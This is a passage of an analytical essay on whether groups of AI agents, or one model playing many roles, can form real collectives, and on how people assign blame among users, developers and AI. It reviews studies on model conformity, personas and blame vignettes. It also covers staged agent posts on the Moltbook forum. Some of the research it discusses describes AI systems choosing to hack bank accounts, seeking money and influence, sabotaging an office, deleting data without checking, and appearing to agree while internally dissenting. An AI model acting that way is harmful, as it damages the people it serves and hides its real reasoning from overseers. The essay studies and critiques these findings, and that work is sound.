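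In two of the models, the second-biggest difference between roles separated collective ones, such as swarm and hive, from individual ones, such as teenager. A single model can therefore write as a hive in much the same way as it writes as a teenager. We may be able to infer from a chatbot's use of "we" which character it is playing, but not how many agents there are.

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) objects that role-play normally requires an actor. A character in an improvised play sounds angry because a real person intends to sound angry. If nothing behind a chatbot has intentions, we need another explanation of why it helps to treat its characters as if they had intentions. One answer compares the model to the Surrealists' game of exquisite corpse, in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of it. The story usually makes sense, though no player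 is its author. Shevlin thinks this comparison fits older models better than current assistants, which keep a stable character, take in new information and cooperate with others.

If he is right, something behind Nadia's panel may have beliefs in a limited sense. But it would be one thing writing all five parts, so agreement among them would still not be a consensus.

### Claims inside a pretence

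An actor who plays a doctor and tells another character to stop taking her pills hasn't given anyone medical advice. On Marsili's account of assertion, a speaker is committed to a claim only if he presents it as true, and everyone in the theatre knows the actor isn't doing that. If a woman in the audience goes home and throws away her own pills, the actor doesn't have to defend his line. But if the theatre prints the line in a leaflet about healthy living, it invites people to rely on the advice and has to answer for it.

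A claim made in a shared pretence commits nobody as long as it stays there. When someone relies on it outside, we can ask who invited them to. Suppose Nadia wanted the panel for a scene in her novel. Then nobody has told her anything about her father. If she later phones him and says that five doctors want him to stop taking his drug, she is making the claim herself, and she is wrong that there are five doctors. If a company sells the panel to patients as a second opinion, it invites them to rely on the panel's advice, whether or not Nadia repeats anything.

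In the original story, Nadia was only partly pretending. She knew that Dr Adeyemi didn't exist, but the bruises were real and she wanted to know what to do about them. Textbooks sometimes teach chemistry through a conversation between an invented teacher and pupil, and the author is still committed to the chemistry. Similarly, Nadia's request for role-play doesn't make the advice about the drug part of the pretence. It is harder to say whether the chatbot's developer is in the same position as the textbook's author, because nobody at the company wrote or read the advice.

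The pretence must also be shared, so a company can't rely on it if its own product encourages people to forget it. Shevlin distinguishes ironic attributions of thoughts and feelings, like those we make to film characters, from sincere ones. He argues that some companion chatbots are designed to wear down the user's ironic distance, so keeping it up takes constant effort. He cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom had at some point believed that their chatbot was sentient or conscious.

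Some programs also let a character's words have real effects. If Dr Ek writes that she is cancelling the prescription and the chatbot has access to the pharmacy's computer, the father stops getting his pills. Shanahan and colleagues accept that when role-play has such effects, the distinction between acting and pretending to act starts to look moot.

### Three ways to build a panel

A clinic that wanted a panel of five AI doctors could do what Nadia did and have one model write all the parts in one text. This would not bring the panel any closer to being a real group, because the same model would write every speech from the same text, and each speech would influence all the later ones.

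The clinic could instead run five copies of the model separately, each with its own instructions, and let them exchange messages. The copy playing Dr Brandt could then write down an opinion before receiving Dr Adeyemi's. One copy might have the blood tests and another the list of drugs, so each would have information the other lacked. The clinic could also set up a vote in which a dissenting copy could affect the result. Unlike Nadia's panel, this one would have separate contributors and a procedure.

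But the copies share everything they learned in training, including the mistakes. Suppose each copy is right 80% of the time, and their shared training makes them give the same answer to half of all questions, while they answer the other half independently. They will then all be wrong about 10% of the time, whereas five equally accurate, independent doctors would all be wrong in about one case in 3,000.

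Using models from five different companies removes some of these shared mistakes, but not all, because companies train their models on much of the same writing and with similar methods.

Neither of the last two panels clearly meets Collins's conditions for a collective. A vote would give them a group-level procedure, but a copy may go along with the result only because the clinic's software ignores everything else, and that falls short of the commitment Collins requires of members. The clinic is also a group, and it can authorise any of the three panels to advise its patients. If it does, the advice is the clinic's, even if a single model wrote all five parts.

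### Voices that nobody asked for

Nadia asked for five characters, but Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that some models produce several voices without being asked. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary chat models built from the same base models. Developers train reasoning models to write out their working before they answer. The study compared the models' working on 8,262 problems in subjects such as mathematics, science and logic.

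Another language model, acting as judge, counted questions followed by answers, shifts of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and reconciliations. In texts of similar length, questions followed by answers appeared about 35 percentage points more often in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in its ordinary counterpart's, and shifts of perspective about 21 points more often. The judge also estimated how many perspectives each text contained, gave each a personality and a field of expertise, and assigned every word to one of them. When DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", the judge found seven perspectives in its reasoning. One proposed new wordings, and another objected when a proposal added something that wasn't in the original.

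To test the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 public debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of how many people were speaking correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86). It assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

The test shows that the judge can tell people apart when several are talking, but it can't show that several people are talking whenever the judge finds several voices. A good playwright can write a quarrel that sounds like two people, and someone solving a crossword alone may mutter "No, that can't be right" and "What about an anagram?"

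A further experiment tested whether the conversational style improves the answers. In a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, Kim and colleagues found a pattern of activation that tends to occur with exclamations like "Oh!" in conversation. They strengthened this pattern while the model played Countdown, a number game in which the player might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%.

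This is strong evidence that the pattern matters, but weaker evidence that conversation does. Strengthening a random conversational pattern raised accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. The "Oh!" pattern also made the model check its results against the target much more often. Surprise may help mainly by leading to checking, which a person can do alone.

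Next, they used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output that earn rewards. A small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, practised Countdown and earned rewards only for correct answers and the right format. Over 250 rounds of training, its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. Conversational behaviour also became more common, although it was not directly rewarded. By round 120, the judge found two personas in the model's working, and they referred to themselves as "we". Conflicts increased, but reconciliations hardly did.

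They also trained some models on dialogues between several characters before this training, and others on monologues that solved the same problems. After 40 rounds, the Qwen models that started with dialogues were right about 38% of the time, compared with 28% for those that started with monologues. For a second small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the figures after 150 rounds were 40% and about 18%. Conversational text therefore seems to help small models learn, at least on this game. However, the Qwen model that started with neither eventually caught up with the one that started with dialogues.

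None of this shows that the model contains several agents. The same network produces every word from the same growing text, as it did for Nadia's panel. Mathematicians who work alone also write "we". Kim and colleagues deliberately don't say whether such a text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion. Either way, the second voice isn't an independent opinion about the answer.

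### What a persona changes

If one model plays both a cautious doctor and a bold one, we might still hope that their different personalities make their agreement more informative. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a persona affects what a character does. They took forty stories and scripts, stopped each one somewhere past the middle, and had a language model play all the main characters from there. They repeated this with six models from different companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Other models ran the story's world and judged the results.

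At each important choice, they also tested what the model would do without the persona by removing the character's personality and goals and leaving only the name, location and factual memories. A judge placed each action on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose and cross a line. It also decided which steps fitted the persona, without seeing what the character had done.

There were 3,846 such choices, and the main analysis used the 2,824 made by characters who had kept their personas throughout. In about three quarters of these, the model's action fitted the persona even when the model wasn't given it. A character could therefore behave as its description required even if the description made no difference. Adding the persona changed the action to a different one that fitted in only 7% to 18% of choices, depending on the model.

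Zhang and colleagues found almost no relation between how accurately the characters described their own traits and how often the persona changed what they did. One character, Isolde, was supposed to put her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and she said so in every interview the researchers held with her during the story. But when her persona called for a forceful action, she made a more cautious choice, as did the model without the persona.

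A bold Dr Adeyemi and a cautious Dr Brandt may sound different but both recommend what the model would have recommended anyway. If so, their agreement would be weak evidence, even if neither had seen what the other said.

The five-step scale may hide some of the personas' influence, because two very different actions can both count as pressing. Choices in fiction may also be a poor guide to medical advice. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports that when pairs of agents shared risky decisions, even a simple persona systematically changed how much risk they took. How much a persona matters probably depends on whether it is directly relevant to the choice.

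The results also suggest that models from different companies can make similar mistakes. With all six models, the continuations were gloomier and less eventful than the original stories, and left the central conflict further from a resolution. The original writers had resolved that conflict in 39 of the 40 stories, but only 7 of the 240 continuations ended with a character achieving a goal. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. She accepts it in the original, but neither accepts nor refuses it in any of the six continuations. Zhang and colleagues always had a single model play the whole cast, so they didn't test mixed groups, but a clinic that put these six models on one panel shouldn't assume that they would make different mistakes.

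### Copies that discuss a moral choice

The second kind of panel uses separate copies of one model. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had six models rate moral dilemmas alone, and then had two or three copies of the same model discuss them. In the dilemmas they call personal, someone must harm another person directly, for example by pushing one man to his death to save five. In others the harm is less direct, as when someone flips a switch. The copies were told to work towards a shared judgment. They talked for six rounds, and in each round they rated how acceptable the action was from 1 to 7. Each copy then gave a final rating in private.

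The groups found harmful actions more acceptable in the personal dilemmas, but not significantly so in the others. In the personal ones, the odds that a copy would give a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high after a discussion as when the model worked alone. Pairs and groups of three didn't differ significantly. The effect varied a lot between models:

| Model | Effect of the group (log-odds) | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by |
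| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (significant only in threes) | 0.57 | 1.8 |

Human groups shift in the same direction. According to a study that Keshmirian and colleagues cite, this happens because people in groups pay more attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues think groups of models shift for other reasons, with some becoming less sensitive to moral rules and others more impartial between strangers and people they know, depending on the model.

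Their figures support the first explanation better than the second. Five of the six models scored significantly higher in groups on a scale that measures willingness to harm someone for the greater good. On the impartiality scale, five scored lower, three of them significantly, although the text reports an overall increase. Unless the two scales use opposite signs, the groups became more willing to cause harm without becoming more impartial. Llama's groups also became more favourable to some decisions with the worst outcomes, which is hard to call utilitarian.

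The experiment shows that testing a model alone doesn't tell us how its copies will behave together. Each copy's own rating changed, so the group's view is what its members came to think, unlike the water committee's judgment, which no member held. The main comparison also doesn't separate the effect of being in a group from the effect of thinking for longer. A solo model that reconsidered each dilemma six times might have shifted too.

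### Giving in to a majority

Several papers from 2026 help explain why copies that talk to each other end up agreeing. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment with 23 models. Each model answered a question alone, then answered again after being told that several other models all disagreed with it. Models gave up a correct first answer in 22.8% of cases when the question was multiple-choice, and in 71.0% when they had to recall a fact without options. They usually switched to the answer the others had supposedly given.

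The other models' answers came from a script, so an apparent group was enough to change a model's answer. But the same paper also measures how often a model corrects a mistake when the others are right, and concludes that methods for making models more resistant to the group also make them less likely to accept corrections.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) summarises other studies in which models agreed more often with peers that had a similar persona or identity. A clinic that introduced all five copies as senior colleagues at the same hospital might therefore get more agreement without any more evidence.

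Conformity also does more damage when the best answer starts out in the minority. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared discussions among models with discussions among people. Following the majority helped when the majority had a better answer, but when it had a worse one, the group could quickly lose the best answer any member had, especially in groups of models. So if only one of the clinic's copies had noticed the risk of a stroke, the final advice might not mention it after a few rounds of discussion.

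A model that gives in to the majority may not have changed its mind, if it can be said to have one. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal states of agents that had switched to the majority view, and reports that they still represented the premise they had started from. The share of agents that gave in ranged from 8% for one small Qwen model to 90% for Llama. The signs of the original premise were weakest in Llama, but the paper presents this as an observation rather than a finding. In two of the models, mentioning an alternative weakened those signs about as much as giving in did. A unanimous vote among copies may therefore hide disagreement, but nobody can yet determine a copy's real opinion from its activations.

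Agents might also do less because they expect others to do the work. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and use it to explain why bystanders don't help. (Jiang and Naumov use "diffusion" in a different sense.) *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports 22,500 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4. The models could do a difficult check themselves or go along with others, and the paper concludes that they are vulnerable to a bystander effect. But no agents exchanged messages during the trials, so the experiment measured how a model responds to the idea of having colleagues, which may differ from how it behaves when it really has them.

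Asking the agents who is responsible reveals little about how they behave. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, what agents said about responsibility had little to do with how they compromised. The agents moved towards their partners about as much as people did, but showed little sign of adjusting to each other in return. If a copy on the clinic's panel says it takes full responsibility for the advice, the clinic has learned little about how carefully that copy checked it.

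*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) treats diffusion of responsibility as one way a team can behave badly even when each agent was trained to behave well. It suggests giving one agent authority over the outcome, which Naumov and Tao's result about elected dictatorships would also support. The clinic could do this by letting one copy approve or reject whatever the panel proposes. That might make a careless consensus less likely, but the copy would be responsible only in the sense that its decision settled the matter. If Nadia's father had a stroke, he couldn't get an apology or compensation from the copy, and the clinic would still have chosen to let it decide.

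## Experiments on whom people blame: persons, groups or machines

Suppose Nadia's father takes the panel's advice, stops his drug and has a stroke. His neighbours argue about who is to blame. One blames the chatbot and another the company that sells it. A third blames Nadia for asking a chatbot at all, and a fourth thinks her father should have phoned his doctor.

Psychologists study such disagreements with vignettes, which are short stories followed by questions that participants usually answer on a numerical scale. The researchers change a detail of the story, randomly assign each participant to one version, and compare the average answers. If participants blame a company more in the version where it skipped its safety tests, the skipped tests probably explain the difference, because the assignment was random.

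An average of this kind measures how people attribute blame, not who deserves it, so the experiments have only limited relevance to the philosophical dispute. They can test claims about what ordinary people think of groups, and they may help explain why people blame a group that doesn't exist.

### A board whose members all objected

In 2003 Joshua Knobe found that people are much more likely to call a bad side effect of someone's action intentional than a good one. In *The Group Knobe Effect*, Michael and Szigeti (2018) tested whether people judge the actions of groups in the same way. In their story, a company's board approves a new programme to increase profits. In one version, the board knows that the programme will also harm the environment and announces that it doesn't care. In the other, the programme will help the environment, and the board again doesn't care.

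Sixty-five people rated, from 0 to 8, how far they agreed that the board had intentionally harmed or helped the environment. The average was 7.5 for harm and 1.3 for help. Another 75 people gave the board an average of 7.2 out of 8 for blame and 3.5 for praise.

The next experiment addressed a possible individualist objection, that these readers were simply thinking about the directors. Its 102 participants read that every director had personally opposed the programme and tried to prevent it, but that the interests of the company and its shareholders had prevailed and the board had decided to go ahead. Still, 76% agreed that the board had harmed the environment intentionally, with an average rating of 6.9. Michael and Szigeti report the same pattern for blame and praise in stories designed to stop readers from thinking of the members one by one. They conclude that ordinary people are collectivists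 about what groups intend and what groups are to blame for.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond what the board experiment shows. The story doesn't explain how a board can approve something that every director tried to prevent. Readers may well assume that the directors gave in at the vote, and blame them for it. The question was only about the board, so we can't distinguish these readers from ones who would acquit every director. About a quarter of the readers didn't agree that the board had acted intentionally, so the high average may also hide a real division of opinion. Some of the effect may also come from the wording, since "intentionally helped the environment" sounds wrong for a benefit nobody was aiming at, whether the agent is a board or a single person.

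Michael and Szigeti accept that ordinary people may be wrong about groups, but they think individualists then have to explain why the mistake is so common. One explanation is that we say "the board" because we don't know which director did what. This fits the first two experiments well enough, because anyone who used "the board" as shorthand for the directors would judge it as Knobe's participants judged individuals. It fits the third less well, because readers in that experiment knew that each director had objected.

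### What makes a crowd look like one thing

Psychologists call the degree to which people see a collection of individuals as a unit its entitativity. It is high when the members are close together, resemble one another and share a common fate. In *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off*, Waytz and Young (2012) found that the more people credit a group with a mind of its own, the less mind they attribute to its members. People watching a football crowd sing in unison, for example, may think the crowd wants something but see each fan as only singing along.

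Experiments suggest that members of a close-knit group can seem to think less for themselves and still get more of the blame for what someone else did. Association for Psychological Science's *Can Companies, Political Groups or Organizations Have a Single Mind?*, a summary of the research, reports that participants who assigned a single mind to a group also held its body of members responsible for what the group did. *Linking Group Entitativity and Perceivers' Implicit Theories to Collective Blame*, a conference presentation of two experiments, reports that the more unified a group seems, the more people blame members who didn't directly cause the harm. People infer that these members contributed indirectly or have a similar character to the wrongdoer.

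In the experiments reported in *Lost in the Crowd*, people attributed less mind to an individual the larger her group was, and more if she looked different from the others or stood apart from them. *The Paradox of Group Mind* suggests that the trade-off may depend less on the group itself than on whether people focus on the whole or on the individuals. If so, a newspaper could shift its readers' judgments without reporting any new facts, by changing "Board poisons river" to "Nine directors poison river".

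The features that make a group look unified do not include a procedure for making decisions. Thirty strangers in matching red raincoats at a bus stop look more like a unit than a company's directors who live in six countries and vote by email, but only the directors could be a group agent. The Mill Lane letterhead similarly made forty households look like one body. Copies of a language model resemble one another far more than neighbours do, and they may all write in the same style and reach the same conclusion. We should therefore expect people to see them as a unit even if they have no way of deciding things together.

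### A person, a company and a robot

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested whether people blame machines as they blame persons or groups. In their story, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is either an employee, a subcontractor called Jarvis Ltd., or an artificially intelligent robot that can make its own decisions. Jarvis either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Either a dry season follows and many people fall ill, or a rainy season dilutes the fertiliser and nobody does. Each of the 513 participants included in the analysis read one of the twelve resulting versions.

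Jarvis's knowledge affected blame most, accounting for about 22% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, compared with about 4% for the kind of agent Jarvis was. Participants thought the action about equally wrong whichever agent did it, and blamed the company almost exactly as much as the employee. They were as willing to say that the robot "knew" about the pollution as to say that the employee did, even when they could choose the more cautious statement that it "had information".

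When people fell ill, though, participants blamed the robot significantly less than the employee or the company. They even blamed it less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect, and their preferred explanation is that an actual injury makes us look for a human being who is really responsible. If nobody is hurt, we don't need to find one and can blame the robot freely.

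This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure how much readers blamed the farming company that had put a robot in charge of its fields. The effect is also uncertain. With about 43 people per version, the difference between the robot's two outcomes was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and wasn't significant when it didn't.

The result for Jarvis Ltd. doesn't favour collectivism either, because readers may have pictured a manager who read the label on the fertiliser and ordered it anyway. Unlike Michael and Szigeti's board, Jarvis Ltd. has no members in the story whom a reader could acquit.

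Stuart and Kneer say that such attributions don't settle whether a machine can properly be blamed, but that if people widely blame machines, the practice will eventually matter morally and legally. That may be true in the sense that courts and companies will have to deal with it. But even if a whole village blamed the Mill Lane association for thirty years, the association couldn't have written the letter.

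### A user, a program and its developer

Harm from an AI system usually involves several parties. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants to rate each party separately. In the basic story, Henry Brown asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Fifty participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also thought the AI had done more to cause the losses and had been better able to foresee them.

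The next study varied how much the AI decided for itself, with between 52 and 56 people reading each version:

| What happened | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brown tells the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 |
| Brown asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| Brown mentions his political plans, and the AI decides to acquire money and influence for itself | 49 | 73 |

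People shift most of the blame from Brown to the AI when the AI chooses the crime. Whether the AI also chose the goal then makes no measurable difference, although most people would worry more about a program that seeks power for itself than one that misunderstands a request. However, both the AI's autonomy and Brown's intent change between the first two rows. Brown intends a crime when he orders the hacking, and the story describes him as "a malicious user", but he is an ordinary user when he only asks for money.

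Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. Putting the two studies together, we can compare a person and an AI in the same position:

| What the party did | Blame for a person | Blame for an AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the order to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| Carried out an order to hack it | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for quick money | 50 | 26 |
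| Was asked for money and chose to hack | 94 | 74 |

The person gets at least 20 points more in every row. This agrees with Stuart and Kneer's finding that people blame a robot less than a human who does the same harm. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a machine as having less choice. If a computer tells a man to rob a bank, he can refuse, so we assume he wanted to do it if he goes ahead, whereas a program that follows an order may seem to have had no alternative. This explanation fits the second row best. In the last row, nobody had ordered the AI to commit a crime, but it still got less blame than Brown did for the same decision.

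A further study added the AI's developer. In the version where Brown orders the hacking, the developer had learned from its own safety tests that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants rated Brown's blame at 88, the developer's at 78 and the AI's at 49. They thought the developer, not Brown, had been in the best position to foresee the harm.

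In the version where Brown only asks for money, the developer hadn't tested the system properly, and Brown went shopping and left it unsupervised. People blamed the developer and the AI to a similar degree. Adding the developer hardly changed how much they blamed the AI, but they blamed Brown significantly less, even though leaving the AI unsupervised should, if anything, have made him look worse. In the version where Brown ordered the crime, adding the developer didn't change how much people blamed him.

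Carro and Lagnado think these results count against the idea of a responsibility gap, because participants still held humans responsible when the AI had chosen the crime. But a gap can exist even when people blame someone, because they may be wrong to do so. Besides, there was no gap in the stories with a developer, because the developer had either ignored the safety tests or failed to do them. A better experiment would describe a developer that did every test anyone could reasonably ask for and a user who made an innocent request. If readers still blamed the developer as much, that would show how strongly people want to blame someone, but not that the developer was the right one to blame.

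The last study is the most relevant to groups. Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the crime, participants gave the language model 70 for blame, the tool 79 and Brown 28. Other participants, who had read about a single AI, gave Brown 50. Participants didn't have a fixed amount of blame to divide, so they could have blamed both components without blaming Brown less. Describing one machine as two parties seems to have been enough to make the person look less guilty. When Brown had ordered the hacking, describing the AI as two components made almost no difference.

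If this is a general tendency, it gives companies a reason to describe their products as teams. Nadia's chatbot would be the same program under either description, but "five specialists advised him" might make everyone else involved look less important. However, the experiment measured the effect on a user, and it may not be as large for a company.

### Where blame goes when the machine can't take it

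People can blame a machine on a rating scale without anyone having to pay, but in court somebody has to pay, and an AI system can't. In a November preprint, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four cases, which were about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that deployed it, and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

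In the first round, 36% of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. They did so in about four in ten verdicts on the manuscript and the lost data, where the company had also contributed to the harm, and less often in the other two cases. Jurors who thought the AI systems they used every day could plan or feel were hardly more likely to blame the AI. Some seem to have regarded it as an independent wrongdoer. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting business data without checking with anyone, and thought the company shouldn't get a separate share. Another blamed the AI for deleting files but added that it could delete them only if the company's settings allowed it.

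What happened in the second round is easiest to see from three jurors who had given identical verdicts on the leaked manuscript, which an editor had entered into an AI system:

| | Victim | User | Company | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First verdict of all three | 10% | 35% | 40% | 15% |
| Juror A's second verdict | 10% | 35% | 55% | |
| Juror B's second verdict | 12% | 41% | 47% | |
| Juror C's second verdict | 25% | 45% | 30% | |

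Juror A gave the company all of the AI's share. Juror B kept the other parties' shares in the same proportions as before and scaled them up to 100%. Juror C gave more to the victim and the user and actually reduced the company's share. Nguyen and colleagues call it blame leakage when the AI's share goes to the victim or the user and not to the company. They measure it in two ways. If the company should take over the whole of the AI's share, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, or 73%. If jurors may scale up the other shares as Juror B did, blame leaked in 26 of 95, or 27%. (The second measure leaves out two verdicts that had put all the fault on the AI.)

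The 73% figure depends on who should answer for an AI. Nguyen and colleagues give legal arguments for making the company answer, but say that they don't necessarily accept this view themselves. If a juror thought of the AI as the company's product, the 15% assigned to the AI was presumably the company's fault and should have gone back to the company. But a juror who thought the AI had acted independently has no obvious reason to give its share to the company, and scaling up everyone else's share seems a fair way to deal with a wrongdoer who can't pay. The 27% figure is therefore better evidence that something went wrong. Even 27% may be too high, because every juror gave the second verdict without the AI on the list, so we don't know how many would have changed their minds just from being asked twice.

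Juror C's verdict shows why leakage matters. Suppose the author lost $100,000 and the court deducts the victim's share of the fault. Her compensation would fall from $90,000 to $75,000, even though the only new information, that a machine can't be at fault, is not about what she did.

In a third round, some of the jurors learned about a legal rule under which compensation changes abruptly at a threshold, for example one that gives nothing to a victim who bears half the fault. Only 10 of their 258 verdicts then crossed the threshold, versus 3 of 131 in a comparison group. One juror who crossed it lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation as before. Most people didn't adjust their findings to get the payment they wanted, though they might be more tempted with a real victim in front of them.

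### From one machine to all of them

The neighbours might also conclude from the father's stroke that no chatbot can be trusted. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) studied how one agent's wrongdoing affects opinions of others like it. In their first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a person or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and disrupts everyone's work. In a neutral version, the assistant installs ordinary software and nothing happens. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and such assistants in general were to do various immoral things.

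The wrongdoing raised the rating for chatbot assistants in general from 2.7 to 3.9, and for human assistants in general from 2.7 to 3.5. The difference between these two increases wasn't statistically significant. The individual wrongdoers' ratings rose more, by 1.9 points for the chatbot and 2.6 for the person. (The paper's text reports the larger rise for the chatbot, but its own averages show the opposite.)

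In a second experiment, the assistant was called Ezal, and 684 people gave their opinions of AIs in general and humans in general. This time a human Ezal's wrongdoing didn't change people's opinion of humans, but an artificial Ezal's did change their opinion of AIs. Participants still judged the artificial Ezal less harshly than the human one. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike because AIs are outsiders, much as people tend to think that members of another human group are all the same.

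Part of this reaction may be reasonable. If one copy of a model sabotages an office, that is good evidence about what other copies would do, and much better evidence than one dishonest secretary provides about other people. It is poor evidence about a different company's model. The ratings were also about how AIs are likely to behave, not whether they are to blame for what Ezal did, and a person can distrust every chatbot after the father's stroke without holding them all responsible for it.

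None of these experiments asked people to judge several AI agents that agree with one another, or a group that only appeared to exist. Stuart and Kneer proposed comparing groups of people, groups of AIs and mixed groups, but didn't do it in this study. Nadia's panel would make a good vignette. Some participants could read that one AI doctor told her father to stop taking his drug, others that five AI doctors discussed it and agreed, and others that five agreed but a single model had written all their speeches. All participants would then rate the doctors, Nadia, her father and the company.

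The research on perceived unity suggests that people would treat five doctors who agree as one body when assigning blame. Carro and Lagnado's work on a divided AI suggests that Nadia might get less blame than if she had asked a single chatbot. The most informative comparison would be between the two versions with five doctors. If participants learned that one model wrote every part and still blamed the panel just as much, they would be responding to the appearance of agreement, since they would know that no separate doctors had agreed.

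## Two cases from 2026: Moltbook and the attack on Hugging Face

In January 2026, many people judged a crowd of AI agents outside of any experiment. Moltbook, an online forum like Reddit, had just opened, officially only to AI agents. Within three days, more than 150,000 agents had registered. Some wrote about being conscious, some founded a religion about crustaceans, and some published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), the press presented the agents as choosing on their own to discuss consciousness and becoming hostile to humans.

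So a claim against humanity was going round in the name of "the AIs", much as the accusation against the builder had in the name of Mill Lane. The attribution could be wrong because people wrote the manifestos, or because the agents that wrote them weren't speaking for any group. Most of the research on Moltbook concerns the first possibility.

### Who was posting

Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that starts a language model on a schedule and gives it text files to read. One file describes the agent's personality and another holds its memories. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) points out that any language model can run on these files. The model then reads the forum and decides whether to post. An owner could write "You despise humanity" in the personality file, and the agent would keep posting manifestos without any further input from the owner.

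10a Labs (2026) calls this delegated agency in *When Agents Talk*, a study of security risks on the forum. People decide what the agents believe and how they talk, but the agents also react to one another, so the results may be outside any single person's control.

People could also bypass the agents. Li recounts that the security firm Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone, and that about 17,000 human accounts were running the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that people could use the exposed system to post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most famous screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that weren't on Moltbook. 10a Labs also identified two spam campaigns that, at their peak, posted about 5,000 times in one minute.

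### Reading the clock

Li tried to measure how much of Moltbook was human by looking at when each account posted. The forum's instructions told agents to leave at least four hours between visits. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person who prompts an agent does so whenever he feels like it. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the times between posts:

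CoV = standard deviation of the intervals / mean interval

If an agent posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours, its CoV is below 0.2. If the gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 9, 0.5 and 10.2 hours, the mean is still four hours but the CoV is above 1.1. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced, and left the rest undecided.

The data covered 55,932 agents over fourteen days. Only the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times could be scored. Of these, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between.

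Li then searched for the origins of six themes that had made Moltbook famous. For each one, Li found the first account to use certain keywords, and compared how common the theme was before and after a shutdown. (The forum went offline on 31 January because of the security breach and came back on 3 February.)

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in the theme's share of posts | Li's verdict |
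| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| The crustacean religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Hostility to humans | In between (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the forum |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

Many agents called their owners "my human." Moltbook's instructions had suggested that agents write about how they had helped their human that day. None of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous agent, and Li concludes that humans probably staged the manifestos and the talk of consciousness through AI.

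### What the clock can't show

An agent wakes on a schedule but decides each time whether to post. If it wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, its CoV is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts half the time has a CoV of 0.71, so Li's method can't classify it even though no person has intervened. Its CoV falls below 0.5 only if it posts more than three times out of four. The first account to express hostility to humans had a CoV of 0.88, which an agent would also have without human intervention if it posted a little over a fifth of the times it woke.

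The shutdown may have distorted the scores much more. It lasted about 68 hours by Li's own timestamps, although Li gives its length as 44. An agent that posted every four hours except during the shutdown, with nineteen intervals of four hours and one of 68, would have a CoV of almost 2 and count as human-influenced. Li describes removing intervals of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the 68-hour gap. If the gap stayed in, the method misclassified every agent on a strict four-hour schedule that posted both before and after the shutdown. This could help explain why 47.9% of accounts looked autonomous when Li examined only the first days after the restart, compared with 15.3% over the whole fortnight.

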